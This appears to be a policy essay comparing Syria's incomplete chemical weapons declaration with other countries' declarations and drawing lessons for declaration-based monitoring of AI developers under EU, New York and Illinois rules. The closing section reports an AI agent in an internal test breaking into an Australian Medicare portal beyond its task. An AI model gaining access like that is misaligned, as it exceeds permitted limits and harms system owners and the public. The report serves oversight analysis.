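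Katoub told Arms Control Today that he did not "believe that we'll be able to have a 100-percent accurate declaration". He blamed the Israeli strikes and the fighting in the region. Older obstacles include the munitions that Assad's officials sent to a smelter and the stock that Syria apparently used or destroyed before 2013 without keeping proof. Even honest officials with access to every archive may not find the missing information.

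Katoub's doubt about accuracy applies even more to completeness. Although Syria can correctly describe the bombs in its stores, it cannot be sure that it has found them all.

The OPCW may run short of money for the search before it runs out of evidence to pursue. In May the Secretariat estimated it needed another 1 million euros for its work in Syria in 2026 and 12.5 million for 2027. By September voluntary contributions covered both years, according to the American representative. But in early October Dallafior warned that the OPCW was running out of money because members, the United States above all, had not paid their regular dues on time. She said it might have to cut core activities, "including in relation to Syria deployments", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*. The voluntary contributions will be of limited use if the OPCW cannot pay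 the staff who carry out the missions to Syria.

On 13 October, during Dallafior's first official visit to Damascus, she and al-Shaibani discussed a roadmap for closing the file, with progress measured by milestones such as the destruction of the 42 bombs. Milestones work well for things that can be counted, such as sites visited and munitions destroyed, but are harder to set for agent that may have been used up at a test range 20 years ago. If Katoub is right, the OPCW's members will eventually have to decide how much of Assad's programme to leave unexplained.

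## Judging whether the incomplete deal was worth having

Politicians and experts have argued about the 2013 deal since the US president, Barack Obama, accepted it. Hardly anyone outside Moscow now defends Syria's declaration as honest, so the disagreement is mostly about what to compare the deal with. The deal clearly failed to rid Syria of chemical weapons, but nobody in September 2013 had a way to do that. Obama's alternatives to the Russian offer were to bomb Syria or do nothing, and it is more useful to compare the deal with those.

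### The case for the deal

Gregory Koblentz, a chemical weapons expert at George Mason University, calls Syria's entry into the Convention "one of the greatest non-proliferation achievements of the 21st century" in The Economist's *Reassessing Obama's biggest mistake* (2023). He bases this judgment on the amount of nerve agent Syria gave up, which he puts at perhaps 1,000 tonnes, enough for about 1,800 attacks the size of the one at Ghouta. In that attack, ten to twelve rockets, each carrying a little under 55 kilograms of nerve agent, killed more than 1,000 people.

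The division is right, but the 1,000 tonnes overstates what Syria could have used. Most of it was ingredients, some of it was mustard, and Syria could hardly have mixed and delivered all of it. The argument still holds, because even a tenth would have been enough for 180 attacks the size of the one on Ghouta.

Kerry, who had negotiated the deal for the United States, argued that without it the weapons could easily have ended up with the Islamic State. The timing supports his argument, because the last declared chemicals left Latakia on 23 June 2014 and the group overran large parts of Syria and Iraq that same summer. Nobody knows whether it would have captured a chemical depot. The group still fired sulfur mustard in 2015 and 2016 despite the deal, but a few mustard shells are much less dangerous than a warehouse full of sarin ingredients.

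Israel had more reason than most countries to care, since Syria had built its arsenal to deter an Israeli attack. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, urged Kerry to seek an agreement with Russia instead of striking Syria, according to The Algemeiner's *Netanyahu Backed U.S.-Russia Chemical Weapons Deal for Syria* (2013). In May 2014 he called the deal "the one ray of light in a very dark region", in an interview reproduced in the Embassy of Israel's *Iran and Syria*. He added that Syria might not have declared everything.

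His government also acted on this view. In January 2014 it decided to stop giving the public gas masks, which it had been issuing since around the time of the 1991 Gulf War (Associated Press, 2014). The Jerusalem Post's *Cabinet orders cessation of gas mask distribution* adds that emergency services would get the kits still in production, and that defence officials would review the decision by the end of the year. The decision is better evidence than a speech, because Israelis could have died if the government was wrong. It was also rather early, since Syria had shipped out only about 4 per cent of its most dangerous chemicals by the end of that month.

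Defenders also credit the deal with ending large-scale production. That claim is a little weaker than the one about the stockpile, because in June 2026 Syria's new government declared a production facility that Assad's government had left out, but there is no public evidence that anyone in Syria made nerve agent in bulk after 2013. Lockie reports in *Top Obama administration officials admit deal to remove chemical weapons from Syria* that Robert Einhorn, an arms control adviser at the State Department under Obama, thought the sarin used in the 2017 attack on Khan Sheikhoun most likely came from a hidden reserve.

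The last benefit came more than a decade later. Syria was already a member of the Convention when Assad fell, and the Congressional Research Service's *Current Issues for Syria's Chemical Weapons and Nuclear Weapons Programs* treats its obligations as binding on the new government. UN Geneva's *Post-Assad Syria faces critical test over eliminating chemical weapons* (2025) reported that by March 2025 the new authorities were working with the OPCW under those obligations. Without the deal, they would have had to join the Convention first and then declare from scratch a programme they had never run.

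Syria's new government would probably have joined the Convention anyway, because it wanted sanctions lifted, so existing membership saved time more than it changed the outcome. The inspectors' eleven years of samples, interviews and site visits may have been worth more than the legal right of entry, since no new government could have produced them quickly.

### The case against the deal

In August 2012 Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a "red line" and change his calculations. A year later Assad's forces crossed it, and Obama did not strike. For many critics this matters more than any quantity of chemicals removed under the deal. Leon Panetta, Obama's former defence secretary, said that once the president had drawn the line "it was important for us to stand by our word". Rex Tillerson, Donald Trump's first Secretary of State, complained of "red lines that turned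 into green lights". The Century Foundation's *Red Line Redux* quotes both men. François Hollande, who was French president in 2013, said in 2023 that the decision not to strike had been decisive for relations between Russia and the West.

Some of Obama's own advisers agreed with them. Phil Gordon, who advised him on the Middle East, thought the United States should have responded militarily, according to the Washington Institute's *Red Line Revisited*.

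Brookings' *The U.S.-Russian Deal on Syria* makes a harsher version of this objection. It argues that Assad had to limit his killing for fear of foreign intervention until the deal removed that worry, and that focusing on chemical weapons implied he could go on killing people by other means. The National Interest's *Is Obama's Syrian Chemical-Weapons Legacy So Bad?* reports that Paul Ryan, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said the agreement had "stabilized the regime".

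The deal helped Assad politically. The OPCW had to work with his government to get the chemicals out, so Washington had to mute its demand for his removal while the operation went on. But the deal did not make him secure. Yacoubian (2017) interviewed about 20 former American officials for *Critical Junctures in United States Policy toward Syria*, and one recalled that Assad nearly fell in 2015. He survived by calling in Iran and Russia. If the deal had stabilised his government as firmly as Ryan claimed, that stability should have lasted longer than two years.

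Obama may not have given up much deterrence by making the deal. The Brookings article describes the American threat as "a weak and not entirely credible one", and Assad's forces gassed the suburb of Ghouta a year after Obama had drawn his red line. The threat did not disappear for good either, since American missiles hit Shayrat air base three days after the attack on Khan Sheikhoun.

Critics have a stronger case against the boasting. Kerry said in 2014 that "we got 100% of the chemical weapons out", a claim that JNS's *Why Assad crossed Obama's red line* rightly calls untrue. Such a claim can persuade governments to stop looking. But the OPCW's staff kept looking, and the same governments kept asking them to, so the boast probably hurt Kerry's reputation more than it hurt the inspections.

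The weapons that Assad kept killed more than 80 people in the attack on Khan Sheikhoun. Weeks earlier, The Century Foundation had written that if Assad had kept some poison, he had so far not dared to use it. In 2026 Mohamad Katoub, Syria's ambassador to the OPCW, listed more than 70 recovered bombs and rockets, raw ingredients for sarin, the chemical hexamine, and equipment for mixing and storing chemicals, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. The OPCW has confirmed the find only in more general terms, but if Syria's list is accurate, the remainder included most of what somebody would need for another sarin attack.

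Koblentz does not dispute any of this. In *Assad loyalists are regrouping* (2026), he warned that the missing weapons could no longer be a low priority. He evidently considers the deal a great achievement even though he thinks the remaining weapons are dangerous.

### What strikes in 2013 might have done

Obama abandoned a plan for five destroyers to fire cruise missiles at more than 50 sites over 72 hours. Derek Chollet, then an assistant secretary of defence, later said that such a campaign would "at best" have destroyed 25 to 30 per cent of the chemical weapons. That would be roughly 325 to 390 of the 1,300 tonnes Syria declared.

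Chollet defends the deal, which he calls an "ugly win", so he has an interest in a low figure. But other evidence suggests that bombing was a poor way to remove the stockpile. Steven Simon, another former Obama official, recalls spending much of his time on how to destroy it "without creating a monstrous public-health hazard". *Fate of Syrian Chemical Weapons Uncertain After Assad's Fall* (Rozei, 2025) reported that officials were unsure whether the strikes on Syrian military sites that followed Assad's fall had caused contamination.

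The hidden stock makes surprisingly little difference to this comparison. The share of Syria's chemicals that the deal removed was:

Share removed = 1,300 ÷ (1,300 + hidden tonnes)

The deal would have removed as little as 30 per cent of Syria's chemical weapons stockpile only if Assad had hidden more than 3,000 tonnes. The inspectors could not account for several hundred tonnes. If 500 unaccounted-for tonnes existed in 2013 and Syria hid them all, the deal still removed 72 per cent of the stockpile.

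The hidden weapons would also have remained if Obama had ordered strikes instead. Missiles can only hit sites that somebody has identified, and without the deal inspectors would have had no access.

| Choice in 2013 | Declared stock | Hidden stock | Inspectors in Syria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal | All removed by June 2014 | Still there | Yes |
| Limited strikes | About 910 to 975 tonnes left | Mostly still there | Probably not |
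| No action | About 1,300 tonnes left | Still there | Probably not |

This table is slightly unfair to people who wanted strikes, because the strikes were meant mainly to deter Assad from using chemical weapons, and only secondarily to destroy them. The 2017 and 2018 strikes are the best evidence on whether that would have worked, and they probably deterred sarin attacks more than chlorine attacks.

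If a strike in 2013 had worked just as well, Assad might never have used sarin again, and the people who died at Khan Sheikhoun would have lived. (Investigators have attributed three sarin attacks after 2013 to his government, while an interview in American University's *Syria chemical weapons after Assad* gives the number as seven.) But he would have kept more than 900 tonnes of chemicals, which would have been in Syrian depots when he nearly fell in 2015 and when his army collapsed in December 2024. That seems a bad exchange, although it depends on how likely one thinks it was that someone would have used or stolen the chemicals.

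Yacoubian makes the most careful case for force. She concludes that limited strikes, followed at once by intensive diplomacy, could have reduced the killing. She concedes that this would have been difficult and risky, because the strikes had to unnerve Assad and his allies without starting a wider war. She would also have used the threat of further force to get the chemicals out, so her proposal amounts to a strike followed by the deal.

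A strike followed by the deal would in theory have been better than the deal alone, but it would have been hard to achieve, because Russia persuaded Assad to hand over the chemicals in order to prevent a strike. After a strike, Washington would have needed a credible threat of more, and it was struggling to find support for the first.

A Reuters poll in late August 2013 found 60 per cent of American voters against intervention and 9 per cent in favour. The British parliament had voted against taking part. Obama had asked Congress for approval, and The Century Foundation judged that the House vote looked impossible to win. Lockie points out that Obama had used force in Libya and Yemen without asking Congress, so he could have gone ahead anyway. But once he had asked, it would have been hard to ignore a refusal.

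If the Russian offer had failed, the United States would probably have done nothing. In that case, Assad would have kept his entire chemical stockpile, and Obama's threat of force would have proved empty. Anyone concerned mainly with American credibility should consider that the worst outcome.

Credibility is still the critics' best argument, but it is hard to test. The US National Intelligence Council, which advises the government, concluded that "unenforced red lines in Syria" had damaged American influence in the Middle East. Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues that foreign leaders judge one another by whether they carried out earlier threats. Other scholars think leaders look mostly at power and interests in the current crisis. Any damage to American credibility was unrelated to the false declaration, since it would have occurred even if Assad had declared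 his entire stockpile.

### Poor checking or weak enforcement

A perfect declaration in 2013 would not have prevented most of the chemical attacks that followed the deal, because they involved chlorine. People who call the deal a failure often point to the attacks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Syria Red Line, Three Years Later* (2016) answered Chollet's claim of "a massive success" by correctly noting that Assad was still using chemical weapons.

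Al Mauroni, who directed a US Air Force centre on unconventional weapons, called chlorine "a minor league hazard compared to nerve agents". One tally by opposition sympathisers supports his view, with about 70 deaths in some 130 reported attacks over two years. But the 43 deaths at Douma show that a chlorine attack could kill far more people when the gas entered a building where they were sheltering.

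The penalty that resolution 2118 had promised might have stopped the chlorine attacks. But after the Joint Investigative Mechanism first blamed Syrian government forces in August 2016, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, called sanctions "categorically unacceptable", and Russia vetoed them.

Seven of the ten government attacks on the official list took place after that first finding, though the proportion among all attacks could be quite different. Other governments already knew before those seven attacks that Assad was breaking the rules, and more inspections would not have removed Russia's veto.

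Weak evidence suggests that Assad's forces responded to attention. Reports of chlorine attacks fell sharply in May, June and July 2014, after the OPCW announced its Fact-Finding Mission, and rose again in August. But the lull may just reflect where the fighting was. It also included the weeks when Syria was still shipping out its declared chemicals and had a reason to avoid trouble.

Sarin is different because, if inspectors had found the hidden bombs and ingredients in 2014, the air force would have had much less to drop on Ltamenah and Khan Sheikhoun in 2017. The main harms from the incomplete declaration are those attacks and the risk that someone could still find a forgotten depot before the inspectors do. Weak enforcement may have contributed here too, because the sarin attacks began within weeks of the veto.

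Michael McFaul, Obama's ambassador to Russia, concluded that deals with dictators are dangerous without "a comprehensive, invasive and permanent inspection regime". The 2013 decision gave inspectors something quite close to that, with no end date, but Assad obstructed them and other governments did little to help them use their powers. McFaul's complaint is therefore a rather weak argument against having made the deal, though it is a good one for using such powers.

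### How four other declarations fared

Four other countries show that a declaration can succeed or fail in less extreme conditions than Syria's. Syria was at war, and it had an unusually brazen government and a powerful ally on the Security Council.

After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. Iraq declared chemical weapons and missiles but denied having biological weapons. UN inspectors kept asking why it had imported far more growth medium, a nutrient for growing bacteria, than its hospitals could use. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents. The following month Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, defected, and Iraq then admitted loading the agents into bombs and missile warheads.

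American and British leaders made the opposite mistake in 2003, when they cited inspectors' failure to account for everything Iraq had made as evidence of hidden stockpiles. After the invasion, an American-led search concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s, mostly in 1991, without keeping adequate proof, and that only some old shells remained.

Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, when its leader, Muammar Gaddafi, was trying to repair relations with the West. It declared about 25 tonnes of sulfur mustard, a much larger quantity of chemical ingredients and more than 3,500 unfilled bombs. After rebels overthrew him in 2011, the new authorities reported several hundred artillery shells filled with mustard that he had withheld from the declaration. OPCW inspectors confirmed the find in January 2012.

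Russia's declaration was the largest, at about 40,000 tonnes, and the OPCW certified its destruction in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement and said it had no such programme. The OPCW confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical but did not say where it came from. Vil Mirzayanov, a Soviet chemist, had revealed the Novichok research in 1992, so governments had good reason to ask about it long before the poisoning.

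South Africa's case is the encouraging example, although it involved nuclear material and a different agency. The country had built six nuclear weapons, and by 6 September 1991 it had dismantled them and melted down their uranium. Its agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) took effect ten days later. South Africa declared the uranium but did not mention that it had been in bombs, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not require it to disclose.

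The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) reported no evidence that South Africa's declaration was incomplete. South Africa had let the inspectors into every place they asked to see. One was Vastrap, an air force target range in the Kalahari Desert, where they found a metal shed with a large concrete ramp on its floor and no evidence of nuclear testing. In March 1993 South Africa's president, F. W. de Klerk, revealed the weapons programme, and Vastrap turned out to have two shafts dug in the 1970s for nuclear tests. The inspectors' statement about testing had been correct, since nobody had tested anything there, but a reader would not have guessed from it that Vastrap was a nuclear test site.

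They did much better with the uranium itself. Natural uranium contains a small proportion of uranium-235, the type used in bombs. An enrichment plant concentrates it, and all the uranium-235 that goes in must come out in either the product or the waste. At the pilot plant that had made the bomb uranium, the figures for what went in and what came out did not match. One possible reason was that its managers had measured the valuable product carefully but had taken little care over measuring the waste.

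The team made four more visits. South Africa supplied copies of several thousand records of production, breakdowns and shutdowns, along with technical reports on chemical losses inside the plant. It had also handed over data on electricity use. In the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the team reported that the discrepancy had shrunk substantially and that it was "reasonable to conclude" that the balance was consistent.

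That is a judgement, and an inspector determined to find outstanding issues could have raised several. The figures for a second enrichment plant still did not match, but the team gave that plant lower priority because it made uranium for power stations. South African officials had regarded the natural and depleted uranium used in experimental bombs as ordinary metal, and nobody had kept records of it.

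South Africa had destroyed most of its secret weapons documents by the day before de Klerk's speech. Inspectors could still check its declaration because it had kept routine paperwork from its enrichment plant, some of it from the mid-1970s, which it could legally have thrown away after five years. Syria said that it had no such records for much of its programme. Even with them, inspectors in Syria would have had a harder job, because an enrichment plant cannot produce more uranium-235 than is fed into it, while many ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses and can come from many suppliers.

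| Country | What it declared | What was missing | How it came to light | Years after declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Chemical weapons and missiles (1991) | Biological weapons, among other things | Import records, then a defection | 4 |
| Libya | Mustard, ingredients and unfilled bombs (2004) | Several hundred mustard shells | New government reported them | 7 to 8 |
| Russia | About 40,000 tonnes of agent (after joining in 1997) | Novichok agents, according to Britain; Russia denies it | Poisoning in Salisbury | About 20 |
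| South Africa | Nuclear material and plants (1991) | No material, as far as inspectors could tell; it had not mentioned its former weapons programme | President's announcement | Under 2 |
| Syria | About 1,300 tonnes of chemicals (2013) | Agents, plants and munitions | Sampling, amendments, sarin attacks, then a new government | Under 1 for the first plant, more than 12 for the munitions found in 2026 |

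Four cases cannot show how often states lie in their declarations. Iraq, Libya and Russia are well known because something they had not declared was discovered, and a country that hid its weapons successfully could not be in the table. The table also omits Albania and India, which declared chemical stockpiles and destroyed them without any comparable discovery.

The table shows that Syria was not unique, and that counting what was at the declared sites did not, by itself, expose any of the main omissions. Inspectors came closest in Iraq, where they compared what the country had bought with what it said it had done. Cooperation probably explains much of South Africa's success, but South Africa also had good records and a material that is easier to account for, and one case is not enough to tell how much each contributed.

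Most of the several hundred tonnes that Syria never accounted for may no longer have existed, like Iraq's missing stock. Some of it was certainly hidden, like Libya's shells. The inspectors' findings by late 2026 fit this mixture, though they had visited only a minority of the suspected sites.

Libya's case also helps test the argument about Syria's deal. Gaddafi's declaration was false, and he kept usable weapons for seven years. But by the time civil war broke out in 2011, Libya had destroyed its declared bombs and about half of its declared mustard, so the militias that later fought over the country could not get hold of them.

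## Drawing up and checking a declaration about AI

Iraq, Libya and Syria each gave inspectors a list, and the inspectors had to work out what was missing from it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States now require reports from the companies that build the most powerful AI models, and researchers have proposed that states report their AI projects to one another. Both are declaration-based monitoring, which starts from what the monitored party reports about itself.

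Nearly everything listed in a declaration about AI would be legal, as chlorine at a waterworks is. A company that lists its computers isn't admitting wrongdoing, so it has less reason to lie than Assad did. It may still want to hide a project from competitors, or an accident from customers and regulators.

### What a declaration could list

A declaration about AI could cover chips, data centres, training runs, the results of safety tests and any incidents. AI chips are specialised processors, and companies use thousands of them together in data centres. A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

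| Item | What a declaration could state | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Type, number, owner and location | Count them and compare with sales records |
| Data centres | Address, operator and power supply | Visit them and read the electricity meters |
| Training runs | Dates, site and total FLOP | Compare with the chips, running time and electricity |
| Test results | Model version, tests and scores | Run the tests again |
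| Incidents | What happened, when and to whom | Compare with the victim's computer logs |

Chips and data centres are the most like declared munitions, because inspectors can count them in person. A training run is harder to check afterwards, since the same chips may be used for other work the next day. Incidents are harder still to check, because an outsider who has not heard of one does not know whose logs to read.

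### Duties already in law

The closest AI equivalent of an initial declaration is a notification under the European Union's AI Act. It applies to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, once training has used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that such models pose "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm. According to the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission publishes a list of the models it treats as posing systemic risk. The Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the threshold as under review, so it may change.

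If nobody notifies the Commission of a model, the Commission can put it in this class itself, but only if it learns of the model. The OPCW had no such power in Syria, where only the state could amend its declaration.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, test models, order corrections and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.)

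Some of the requests were about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Those companies were easy to identify because the summaries have to be public, whereas nobody outside a company can see that it has failed to report an incident.

In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). That is a much stronger response than the OPCW's staff could make on their own, and it does not require the votes of 28 governments.

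New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold, and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that these large developers must register with the state by that date. They must renew their registration every two years, or sooner if the model changes owner or the reported facts change materially.

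Registration under New York's RAISE Act does not cover a company's chips, data centres or training runs. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes a statement of the company's identity, contact details and, if it is privately held, its ownership.

Other parts of the law require more. *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the New York State Senate's bill text, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. Every three months they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. They must also report "critical safety incidents" within 72 hours. The incident reports and the internal-use assessments are exempt from the state's freedom-of-information law, so outsiders will have as much trouble judging them as they had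 judging Syria's 714 pages.

The penalties are modest, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in $1 million in under 18 hours. It would rarely report something that could lose it a major customer just to avoid the fine, although bad publicity and the state's new enforcement unit might persuade it to.

Illinois went further with a law, signed on 6 July 2026, that requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits do not begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Developers must also report critical incidents to the state's emergency agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours (Illinois Senate Republicans, *New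 law establishes AI safety and transparency standards*, 2026).

| Law | Date | What developers must report or publish | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office powers since August 2026 | Models above 10^25 FLOP, within two weeks | The AI Office can demand documents and test models |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework; critical incidents within 15 days | No compulsory independent audit |
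| New York RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Registration, framework, risk summaries; critical incidents within 72 hours | A state office reviews reports; no compulsory independent audit |
| Illinois SB 315 | From January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Framework, risk summaries; critical incidents within 72 hours | Annual independent audit |

The table's California entries come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so the table lists no legal duty under it.

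The Illinois law also protects employees who raise safety concerns and gives them confidential ways to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The AI Office has also opened a whistleblower tool. These measures may prove more useful than some of the formal reports, because an engineer at an AI company can write to a regulator from home, while the OPCW's team in Syria could never interview a witness without a Syrian official present.

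### Proposals for agreements between states

None of these laws lets one government check what another is doing with AI. Researchers have been drafting agreements that would. An early example, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), is a draft moratorium on dangerous AI development that includes a limit on computing power. It takes some principles from the Chemical Weapons Convention and others from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

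A year later, *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) drew lessons for AI from earlier security agreements. It concluded that an AI agreement would need strong verification, and suggested inspections of data centres, access to code, and chips that automatically alert an international authority to unauthorised code. It also raised the possibility of permanent seats or extra voting power for the countries that lead in AI. The United States and China might not join without these privileges. But a body that grants them might be no more able to punish its leading members' friends than the Security Council was to punish Syria.

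*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) left two large problems to later research: how cheaters might evade the checks, and how to respond to a state caught breaking the rules. Responding to violations was the harder problem in Syria, and better sensors would not have solved it.

The 2025 proposals cover verification in more detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses self-reporting by states and ways to check those reports. It suggests that, ideally, an international body might approve a safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) before a dangerous model could go ahead. AI safety is still too poorly understood for that, so the report uses limits on training compute as a substitute.

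A compute threshold is a sensible compromise, since inspectors can check a number of FLOP much more easily than an argument about safety. But it can miss a small model that is dangerous and cover a large one that is harmless. The Chemical Weapons Convention supplements its lists of chemicals with the general purpose criterion, but a compute threshold has no such rule.

The same report assumes "substantial political will" among governments to prevent major risks from AI. That is fair for a technical study, but it excludes cases like Syria. Many of the methods that failed there would have worked well enough in a country whose government wanted them to succeed.

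*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) examines how to verify that large-scale AI work follows agreed rules on models, data and code. It describes more than 20 mechanisms, arranged in six layers. Each layer groups similar mechanisms that together cover every part of the verification task, so in principle a second layer could still verify compliance if the first failed. One mechanism uses analogue sensors on AI chips to track how much computing they do.

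The paper also explains why inspectors could not rely only on testing publicly available AI products. Those tests would miss systems that a state or company keeps to itself, such as one built for cyber attacks. They would also show how a model behaves but not how it was trained.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would go furthest. Parties to the agreement would promise not to develop or deploy superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and would help stop anyone else from doing so. They would put any chips and chip factories that could otherwise lead to it under international supervision. The draft compares the agreement with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which tries to contain weapons that already exist, whereas the agreement is meant to keep a new danger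 from appearing.

According to the draft agreement, a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once". If that is right, a declaration under this agreement would have to be far more complete than Syria's. The 2013 deal was worth having even though it was incomplete. An agreement that covered 95 per cent of the world's AI chips would still slow a cheat down, but by the draft's standard it might fail because of the other 5 per cent.

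### Checking a declared training run

The easiest entry to check is a training run at a known site. Suppose, as an illustration with invented numbers, that a company declares a run on 10,000 chips. Each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, the run uses 40 per cent of that capacity on average, and it lasts 60 days:

Training compute = 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (60 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 2 × 10^25 FLOP

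The run would use about twice the 10^25 FLOP that triggers a notification in Europe. It would pass that threshold on its 29th day, so the company would have to notify the Commission by about day 43. If the company had planned all 60 days in advance, it would have known earlier that the run would pass the threshold, and its notice would be due sooner. The run would not reach New York's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would take these chips about 290 days.

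The inspectors now look at the electricity. If each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the site should have used:

Electricity = 10,000 × 1.4 kW × 1,440 hours ≈ 20,000 megawatt-hours

If the meter shows 30,000, there is an error in the declaration or in the inspectors' assumptions. The extra electricity could have run about 4,900 more chips for the same 60 days, or it might have gone to inefficient cooling or to another customer's computers in the same building. Inspectors can tell these explanations apart by counting the chips and examining the cooling plant.

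A reading of 20,000 would support the declaration, but not very precisely. If the estimate of 1.4 kilowatts could be 10 per cent too high, the site might be running another 1,000 or so chips without a noticeable gap. The reading is also a better check on the number of chips than on what they did. Engineers who got 60 per cent of the chips' maximum performance instead of 40 would complete 50 per cent more computing, but electricity use might rise by much less. A meter also cannot distinguish training a new model from answering customers' questions. For that, inspectors would need the software logs or some of the sensors that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes.

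The meter should belong to the electricity supplier, or carry a seal that the company cannot break without leaving a mark. Otherwise the inspectors would be checking the company's declaration against readings the company could have altered.

Even a perfect match says nothing about other sites, where the company could be training a second model.

### Repeating tests and hiring auditors

To check a company's test results, somebody else needs to test the same model. The Commission is building its own secure test environments so that it does not have to depend on what developers tell it, according to etailment. New York has launched a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems independently.

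Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* (2026) points out a weakness in the New York plan: the centre can study only what companies disclose publicly. A developer may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, and may do so with fewer safeguards. Testers who examine only the public version could get every result right and still know little about the system that most needs testing.

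The Illinois auditors may get more access to the company, but the developer will hire them. Companies also hire the auditors of their accounts, and this often works, though it creates a conflict of interest. The audit is also narrower than it sounds, because auditors compare a company's conduct with its legal duties and its published framework. They may find no fault with a company that follows its framework but has failed to notice an incident.

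### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, gave some questions about public medical spending in Australia to an AI agent, a system that can carry out a task on its own, for instance by searching websites. The agent was part of an internal test and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released to parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

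| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
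| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office hears of it | 92 |

The agent saw internal file names and unpublished aggregate statistics, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. The harm was apparently small, but the delay angered the government. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that "it took until September 10 before there was any notification at all", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

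For most of the first 54 days, OpenAI seems not to have known what its agent had done. It found out by reviewing billions of agent test and training runs. A legal deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident would not have shortened this part of the delay.

The next 29 days are harder to excuse. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He conceded that it "should have informed the impacted parties much sooner", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The government was responsible for the last nine days. OpenAI had chosen poorly in writing to an inbox meant for tips from the public, but the agency then took more than a week to tell the Prime Minister's office.

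A 72-hour rule like New York's would have cut the 29 days to three, but it probably would not have applied. In the New York bill, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A cyberattack by a model counts only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. The bill also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Nothing in the public accounts of the Medicare breach, in which an AI agent broke into a government computer system, fits these descriptions, so under this definition the agent's developer apparently would not have had to report it.

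Once Services Australia had the email, it could check the accuracy of OpenAI's report. The agency's staff confirmed the weakness in the portal and went through their logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI described. Checking whether the report was complete was harder, because the Australian government had no way to search OpenAI's data for other incidents. Kwon said that OpenAI had found no incidents involving Australian websites beyond those already public, which by then covered at least five federal and state sites. The company was still working through about 50 petabytes of data on possible incidents worldwide.

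OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting a breach that nobody else had noticed, knowing that the news would embarrass it. It has since notified more than 100 organisations around the world of similar incidents. Assad's government, by contrast, mostly admitted things after inspectors had found them. The Australian government is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this. Such a law could make companies report known breaches faster, provided its definition of an incident covers breaches like this one.

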